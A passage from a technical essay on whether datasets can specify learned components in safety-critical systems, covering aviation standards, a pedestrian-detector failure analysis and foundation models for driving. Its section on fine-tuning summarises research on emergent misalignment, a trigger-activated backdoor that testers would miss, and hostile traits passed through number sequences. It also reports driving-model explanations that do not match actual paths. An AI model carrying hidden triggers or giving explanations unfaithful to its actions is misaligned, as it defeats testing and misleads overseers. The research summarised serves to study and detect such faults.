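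The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that removing an example shifts the weights only slightly. Deep networks often violate these assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

Researchers now usually test such methods by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the real changes in output with the predicted ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report that earlier methods' predictions for large networks often correlate only weakly with the real changes. Their method works back through every step of the training run to calculate how the output depends on each example, and its predictions came close to the best possible. It needs a separate calculation for each output, and the result applies to one training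 run with a fixed seed and order of examples.

Even perfectly accurate attribution would restore only part of the backward link. Engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement that gives the reason for it, but they can trace an output only to a collection of images, each with a small influence. If the team has tagged every image with the dataset requirement it serves, they can trace the output to those requirements too, but the requirements explain why the images are in the dataset and do not justify the output.

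Attribution also ranks only examples that are in the training set. If SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects a construction worker, attribution can identify the training images of pedestrians in business suits that shaped what the detector accepts as normal, but it cannot identify the missing images of construction workers. And when two copies of a model trained on the same data disagree about an image, the disagreement cannot be explained from the data alone. Attribution is most useful for debugging, where annotators can inspect the most influential images if the list looks suspicious.

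### How aviation handles the missing link

Aviation has stricter tracing rules than most industries. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires two-way links between system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level requirements and source code, and between requirements, tests and results. How much tracing is required depends on the software's level of criticality, from A (highest) to E. At Level A, engineers must also examine any instructions added by the compiler that do not trace to the source code.

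Engineers use these links in coverage analysis to search for unintended functions. They derive tests from the requirements alone, run them, and check which code the tests did not reach. Code may be unreached because a test or requirement is missing, because it belongs to a disabled configuration, or because it is dead code, which engineers must remove. This search finds nothing in a neural network because a single test reaches all of the code.

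Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets different objectives for learned components. The table pairs DO-178C's links with their nearest counterparts in EASA's March 2024 concept paper.

| DO-178C | EASA guidance |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | Requirements on the data and on the learning process |
| Links from requirements to code | Links from each dataset to its source data, with every processing step reproducible, and records of training |
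| Links from requirements to tests | Tests of the trained network against its requirements, with an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement |
| Search for code that tests do not reach | No equivalent, but analyses of stability and robustness |

In the replacement chain, the records of one training run give little assurance about the next if small changes to the training data or starting weights produce networks that behave differently. Applicants address this weakness with a stability analysis, in which they examine how the learning process changes when they replace some training examples, introduce label errors or start from different random weights.

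These objectives leave the applicant to establish the link between the intended operation and the data. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence for learning assurance, and that tracing between the two is still difficult.

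SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the standard adds a layer for machine learning between the system and its software. Engineers define requirements for the learned component, manage the data, train the network and verify it. They then implement the network under the existing rules of DO-178C. At this stage they can use conventional tracing again, because they can trace the code that runs the network to a description of its layers and weights. They also have to show that the network behaves in the aircraft as it did after training.

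According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the network they install meets them. This would make the replacement chain depend less on the records in the middle and more on the statistical link at the end.

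None of these documents yet permits a learned component in the most critical functions. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue of the joint standard to supervised learning, up to Level C, in networks that stop learning before use. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

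EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, released in June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level (EASA, 2026).

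Applicants can get approval for individual systems in the meantime. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the avionics company Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network performs a Level D function, and pilots can ignore its advice.

### Diagnosing a failed test

If SMIRK's developers applied the 7% limit to each type of pedestrian separately, the test for the construction worker would fail at about 8%, and they would have to decide what to change. Salay and Czarnecki provide questions for each stage of development, such as whether more data, a different model or a fault-tolerance technique could address the failure. They do not specify what evidence should settle each question, but SMIRK's published results are enough to answer several of them.

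1. **Why did the test fail?** With the anomaly detector switched off, the pedestrian detector missed the worker in only 54 of about 67,600 images at all distances. It recognises him well, so retraining it would not help. The anomaly detector causes the failure.
2. **Does the test match operation?** SMIRK is meant to run in the same simulator that produced the test images, and the labels are exact. With real photographs, the team would have to check the labels and the camera before changing anything else.
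3. **Could a program do the job, or could prior knowledge help?** The cones and spheres in the simulator are rigid, whereas a walking person's outline changes. A rule could stop the anomaly detector from rejecting anything that moves its limbs. It would protect a walking worker but not one who stands still.
4. **Is the requirement right?** It tells the software to reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The anomaly detector can measure resemblance, but it has no way of knowing which inputs are false positives, so it also rejects unfamiliar people. The team should rewrite the requirement to reject objects that are not people, and set a limit on how many people the software may reject.
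5. **Is the data right?** The development data contains no construction workers. The team should require every type of pedestrian in the development data as well as in the verification data, and add figures in more varied clothing. The original worker can then no longer serve as an unseen test case, so the team needs new figures for verification.
6. **Should the model or its settings change?** The target allows 158 false detections in the verification images, and SMIRK made only 23. The team therefore has room to raise the anomaly detector's threshold, but it must choose the new value on development data and check that the cones do not return.
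7. **Can the architecture tolerate the error?** Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. One mistake can therefore prevent the car from braking for a person throughout the encounter. Requiring several rejections before the software gives up on an object would reduce this risk.

The team should change the data and the requirement first, and then it has to retrain the anomaly detector. The pedestrian detector and its training can stay as they are.

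The same failure could have had a different cause. These findings would point to other repairs:

| Finding | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The network misses workers even in its training images | Change the model or the training, for example by giving these errors more weight |
| It finds the workers in its training images but misses new ones | Add more varied images of workers |
| Copies trained with different seeds disagree about the same worker | Add a constraint or more data, because the existing data leaves the answer open |
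| Annotators disagree about whether a figure counts as a pedestrian | Clarify the requirement and the labelling guide |
| The network passes in simulation but fails on real photographs | Collect real images and make the test environment more like the road |

The team has to repeat the tests for both hazards whichever repair it chooses, because an earlier fix for ghost braking led the system to miss the construction worker.

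## Whether datasets can specify pretrained foundation models

SMIRK's developers could list every image used to train their pedestrian detector because they didn't start from pretrained weights. Many teams instead start from a network that someone else has trained. A *foundation model* is a large-scale network of this kind. Its developers pretrain it on very broad data, such as images and text from the internet, and others adapt it to particular tasks, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

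Every version of the dataset-as-specification view assumes that the team knows the task in advance, that someone chooses the data for that task, and that the network's behaviour depends on those data. Pretraining weakens all three assumptions. The people who pretrain a vision model may not know that anyone will use it to detect pedestrians, and they gather images for general use. The finished detector depends partly on those images, which its developers may never see.

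### A stop-sign detector with a truck's weights

The stop-sign detector in Hawkins's worked example is a small example of this. Its developers took a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck, kept the trained weights and continued training on their own images from German roads. Hawkins argues that cars and trucks encounter similar enough scenes that the truck's weights are already close to the right ones. Starting from them makes training faster and, in his view, does not compromise the safety requirements.

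The task was known and the truck's data came from a related task, so the first two assumptions nearly hold. The third does not, because the detector's behaviour also depends on the truck's images. One of Hawkins's data requirements is that "all images used" represent those from the car's camera. Taken literally, this covers the truck's images too, but the checks he describes concern only the German images. A truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's, and the people who labelled the truck's images may have followed different rules for half-hidden signs.

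Fine-tuning would probably correct differences that appear in many of the new images. It has less control over anything those images lack. Suppose a much simplified pedestrian detector gives each object the score

a × (upright body) + b × (wheelchair)

where the quantities in brackets measure how strongly each feature appears in the image. Each fine-tuning image changes b in proportion to the detector's error multiplied by the strength of the wheelchair feature. If no image contains a wheelchair, every change is zero, and b keeps its value from pretraining. With b at 0.8, the detector tends to accept wheelchair users, and with b at −0.8 it tends to reject them. Yet two detectors that differ only in b give identical scores to every fine-tuning image.

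In a real network, features share weights, so fine-tuning can also alter or erase what the network had learned about wheelchairs. In both cases, the fine-tuning data do not determine the result.

The stop-sign team can at least ask the truck's developers what their dataset contained. ISO/PAS 8800 requires evidence that a component has no unintended functions, and the team can search for these with its independent verification data. A foundation model's supplier may not disclose the training data, and the team would have to search for many more possible unintended functions.

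### End-to-end driving and vision-language-action models

Reused weights can also replace far more than a detector. According to a July 2026 Reuters story by Shirouzu, self-driving cars traditionally combine AI with programmed rules and detailed maps, while *end-to-end* driving uses machine learning to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish several kinds of end-to-end systems. Some still produce intermediate results, such as a list of detected objects, and others plan a path without them. The newest are *vision-language-action models*, which extend a vision-language model to also output movements.

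*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a driving model that receives images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and a second network then generates a path for roughly the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

The model is built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and videos. Only 24,700 of these, fewer than 1%, were video samples about driving. NVIDIA added 100,000 new driving samples, along with data from other fields, including healthcare, retail and logistics. It then used recordings from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and, finally, 700,000 video segments labelled with the reason for the car's behaviour. A team could write requirements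 for the last two datasets, but the earlier data also shape how the model interprets a street.

Such a model doesn't have to draw boxes around pedestrians. If it doesn't, the team can't apply a limit on missed pedestrians and has to set requirements on the car's movements instead, such as a minimum distance from any person.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level. Assessors understand a complex system by examining its parts and how they interact, but an end-to-end network has no parts that anyone designed. Retraining can also rearrange any structure that researchers find in it. Salay and colleagues also cited evidence that end-to-end training can require exponentially more data than training separate parts. They warned that limiting learning to components would achieve little if a single component could be as large as the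 whole system.

Industry has not followed that advice. NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Wayve, a London company that trains foundation models for driving, began carrying passengers there with Uber on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). A human still supervises each journey, which the law requires because the cars have private-hire licences (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Mercedes-Benz plans to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, but as driver assistance (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). Bolt, Volvo and others plan vehicles based on NVIDIA's technology, but in October Potter reported that none of the European projects he covered was yet in full commercial service (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving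 Push*).

### What the developers offer as safety evidence

NVIDIA mainly addresses the problem by running a second system, which it calls a classical safety stack, beside the end-to-end network in the CLA. The stack provides redundancy and keeps the car within safe limits. It resembles Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope and has the same drawback. It would cause ghost braking if it braked for every obstacle, and it would need a second pedestrian detector to brake only for people.

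*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) lists further evidence. NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ISO 26262 at ASIL D, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its cybersecurity process, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA had the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, tested in 2025. An operating system can meet ASIL D even if the network running on it misses a pedestrian. The Euro NCAP score reflects how the whole car behaves, including its emergency braking, but only in a limited set of tests.

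Halos Safe, which NVIDIA developed with TÜV Rheinland and others, is more directly relevant. According to Potter, it connects simulations, road trials and monitoring of cars in use through shared scenarios and performance targets, so that a regulator can trace a safety claim to particular tests. This strengthens the last step in tracing a hazard to a test result, but it does not connect the network's behaviour to its pretraining data.

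Wayve has put more emphasis on data. With the University of Warwick, it developed OASISS, a framework for testing datasets against the operational design domain. Innovate UK Business Connect describes the methods as suitable for both separate components and fully end-to-end systems. A method like this can show that the driving data lack, for example, snow at night, but it cannot show gaps in the pretraining data unless someone can inspect them.

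*Alpamayo-R1* also reports results from 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version that did not write explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the stated error of two to three points. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, and the results exclude events in which the car strayed more than four metres from its recorded path. The test is useful for comparing versions of the model, but it is far too small to support a safety target, because even a perfect record in 75 independent scenarios would only rule out a failure rate above about 4%.

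### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Even a team that fully controls the fine-tuning data may not be able to tell from the data what the model will learn. The clearest evidence of this comes from language models.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

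Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The answers in the two insecure datasets contained the same code, and only the reason for it differed. A reviewer who checked those answers against a list of dataset requirements would have found the same flaws in both datasets, although only one produced a broadly hostile model.

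In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and almost never without it. Testers who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*) later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave hostile or harmful answers in up to 40% of cases, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found an internal pattern of activity that strongly influenced the behaviour, and they largely reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred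 harmless examples. Developers can therefore detect and repair some of these changes if they test for behaviour that the fine-tuning data do not mention.

### Traits that pass through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) used training data with no visible connection to the behaviour it produced. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model, the student, on 10,000 of the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

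Hostility, a more serious trait, could pass from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code. Students trained on numbers it generated gave hostile answers almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

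A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the network's output for some input responds to small changes in the weights. The two outputs then differ by approximately JΔ. A training step of size η that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

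Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so to this approximation the step cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the two networks started from different weights, the difference between their outputs does not have this simple form, and the argument fails.

The effect also occurs in image models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of the real digits, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

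Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the transfer of traits in language models is fragile. It depends on a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would continue the text differently, and rewording the prompts usually suppresses it.

These experiments show that inspecting the fine-tuning data is not enough to rule out unrelated faults in a fine-tuned model. None of them tested a driving system, so they do not show that a fine-tuned pedestrian detector will acquire such faults. The second finding matters for teams that use one model to label data for another. *Alpamayo-R1*, for example, describes using another vision-language model to label driving data automatically. These teams should record which base model produced each label, as they already record the version of the labelling rules.

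### Candidates for the specification

Suppose a team builds a pedestrian detector by fine-tuning a general vision model on 50,000 labelled street images. Engineers could propose several things as the detector's specification.

The team knows the task and chose the fine-tuning images for it, so it can write requirements for the fine-tuning set and trace them to hazards. But as the wheelchair example shows, two detectors can fit the same images and disagree about people who are not in them. The requirements specify only part of what goes into the detector, but they are still worth writing because fine-tuning determines what counts as a pedestrian in ordinary scenes and which rules the bounding boxes follow.

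Using evaluation sets as the specification is attractive when the pretraining data are secret, because a test measures the finished detector wherever its weights came from. This approach has the weaknesses of any test set with a pass mark, and pretraining adds another. Public street images have been online for years, so the pretraining data may include the test images. For example, a model might have already seen 400 of the 1,000 people in a test set, and miss 2% of them but 10% of the other 600. Its measured miss rate would be 6.8%, within SMIRK's limit of 7%, even though it would miss 10% of new people. The team can avoid this by testing on unpublished images that it recorded after the supplier finished pretraining.

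OpenAI and Anthropic both use written behaviour documents in training as partial specifications. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which ranks the instructions a model may receive and describes how it should act when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, mostly explains values and priorities, and adds a few absolute prohibitions. Because both documents are in ordinary English, a person or another model has to judge whether an answer complies.

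In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much model specifications leave undecided. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models from several companies. In over 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed substantially. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between the companies' specifications, but the researchers also found contradictions and ambiguities within the specifications themselves.

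A behaviour document for the pedestrian detector could require it to report wheelchair users as people and to err towards false alarms rather than missed people within 50 metres. These rules would settle questions for annotators and testers, but the detector cannot process text, so the document affects the network only through the data, the training and the tests.

A vision-language-action model allows more direct checks. NVIDIA defined 15 driving decisions, such as yielding to a pedestrian or changing lanes, and required each labelled explanation to refer only to things visible before the decision. In one stage of training, a program compared the manoeuvre in the model's explanation with the planned path. This check is a partial specification because it requires the two to match but does not determine which manoeuvre is right. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect of rewarding different properties.

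| Properties rewarded | Explanation score (0–5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good explanation | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Good explanation, match and safe path | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the explanations scored higher but matched the car's path less often. Rewarding the match corrected this. Close encounters fell clearly only after NVIDIA also rewarded safe paths, so each property needed its own reward. In the last row, 17% of explanations still failed the check, including any that the program could not interpret. An assessor therefore cannot rely on the model's explanation of why the car moved. The explanation scores are also weaker evidence than the other columns, because they come from the same kind of AI judge that supplied the reward.

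The remaining proposal is to treat the pretrained model like a purchased program of unknown history. Part 8 of ISO 26262 describes how to qualify existing software components by testing them against their requirements, including under abnormal conditions. The team needs requirements for this, but not the pretraining data. A general vision model converts an image into thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so there is little to test the model against on its own. The team can qualify only the finished detector, for which it can set performance targets and constraints. It has to repeat the tests if it fine-tunes the model again or the supplier releases a new version.

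This is the most workable basis for a safety case when the pretraining data are secret, but like all testing, it cannot reveal a fault whose trigger appears in none of the trials. The team still needs the fine-tuning requirements to control what it can, constraints to check outputs on the road, and a fallback for when both fail.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input

Safety arguments for learned components often rely on recognising inputs that are *out of distribution*, or unlike those the system can handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that an input can be outside either the operational design domain or the part of it that the model has learned. For a sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not recognise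 it because too few training images included one. Even with adequate data, the model may fail on a sign because of how the developers trained the model.

The first of these categories remains clear when the pretraining set is undisclosed, because the team itself wrote the domain description, but the other two become hard to tell apart. If the detector misses a person on crutches, the team cannot tell whether the pretraining data contained too few such people or whether training failed to make use of them, so it does not know which problem to fix.

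The team could measure unfamiliarity against the fine-tuning images, which it does have, but the monitor would then reject people unlike those in the images. The main attraction of pretraining is that the detector may recognise such people. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected a construction worker whom the pedestrian detector had recognised. The monitor could also accept an ordinary-looking scene affected by a false association from pretraining, such as one between wheelchairs and hospital corridors.

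Statistical definitions have the same problem. Hodge and colleagues describe a *covariate shift* as a change in how often different inputs occur while the correct label for each stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images operates at night. To measure the shift from the training data, a team needs to know how common night-time images were in that data. Without that information, it can compare conditions on the road with its own test data and limit its claims to conditions in which it has tested the finished detector.

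### The argument for broader data

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a finite labelled dataset cannot capture the variety of rare situations on the road, whereas a model trained on vast and diverse data may have learned something useful about them. For example, a street dataset might contain no wheelchair users, while a billion internet photographs will contain many. A team that insists on knowing all its data may therefore end up with a detector that is better documented but misses more people. Wu and colleagues do not treat broad training data as a complete solution. They also trace missed groups of pedestrians to limited diversity in the data, and phantom braking to foundation models that developers integrated without adequate checks.

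Broader training helped in Hasan and colleagues' tests on CityPersons, and the broadly pretrained Grounding DINO did better than YOLOv8-L on Penquitt and colleagues' corrected KITTI labels. In 2025, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues showed that little of a detector may now depend on its own dataset. They trained their vision model, *DINOv3*, on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images selected from public Instagram posts. They then froze its seven billion weights and trained only an additional detection network of about 100 million weights, so the labelled data adjusted fewer than 2% of the total. The detector's average precision of 66.1 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, was among the best results at the time. However, that score is averaged over 80 kinds of object, so it does not show how the detector treats unusual pedestrians.

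The measurements in *Alpamayo-R1* are also encouraging but indirect. Cosmos-Reason, which had extra training on the physical world, scored 66.2 on questions about driving videos, compared with 62.2 for the best general model tested. Increasing the driving data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced the error in the predicted path by 13%, but a further increase to two million reduced it by less than 1%. More data of the same kind may therefore bring little improvement on average, which is a reason to look for different data. Compared with a version that did not write explanations, the version that did had about 12% less path error in difficult scenes and about 5% less in ordinary ones. But both versions had the same pretrained base, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of pretraining.

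Pretraining may help less with the rarest cases. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 models that relate images to text and found that each equal step in accuracy on a concept required multiplying the number of pretraining images by the same factor. If ten times as many images of wheelchair users raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, raising it by 30 points would take a thousand times as many. Fine-tuning can then undo part of the gain from pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found that, across ten datasets, retraining all of a model's weights gave accuracy 2% higher on familiar data but 7% lower on unfamiliar data than retraining only its last layer.

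A team can test the claim for its own detector without seeing the pretraining data. It can fine-tune a pretrained network and train an otherwise identical one from scratch, both on street images without wheelchair users, and count how many wheelchair users each misses. If pretraining cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10%, testing each detector on about 200 independent encounters with wheelchair users gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team would have to repeat the comparison for people on crutches, children in fancy dress and every other group for which it wants to rely on pretraining data it has not seen.
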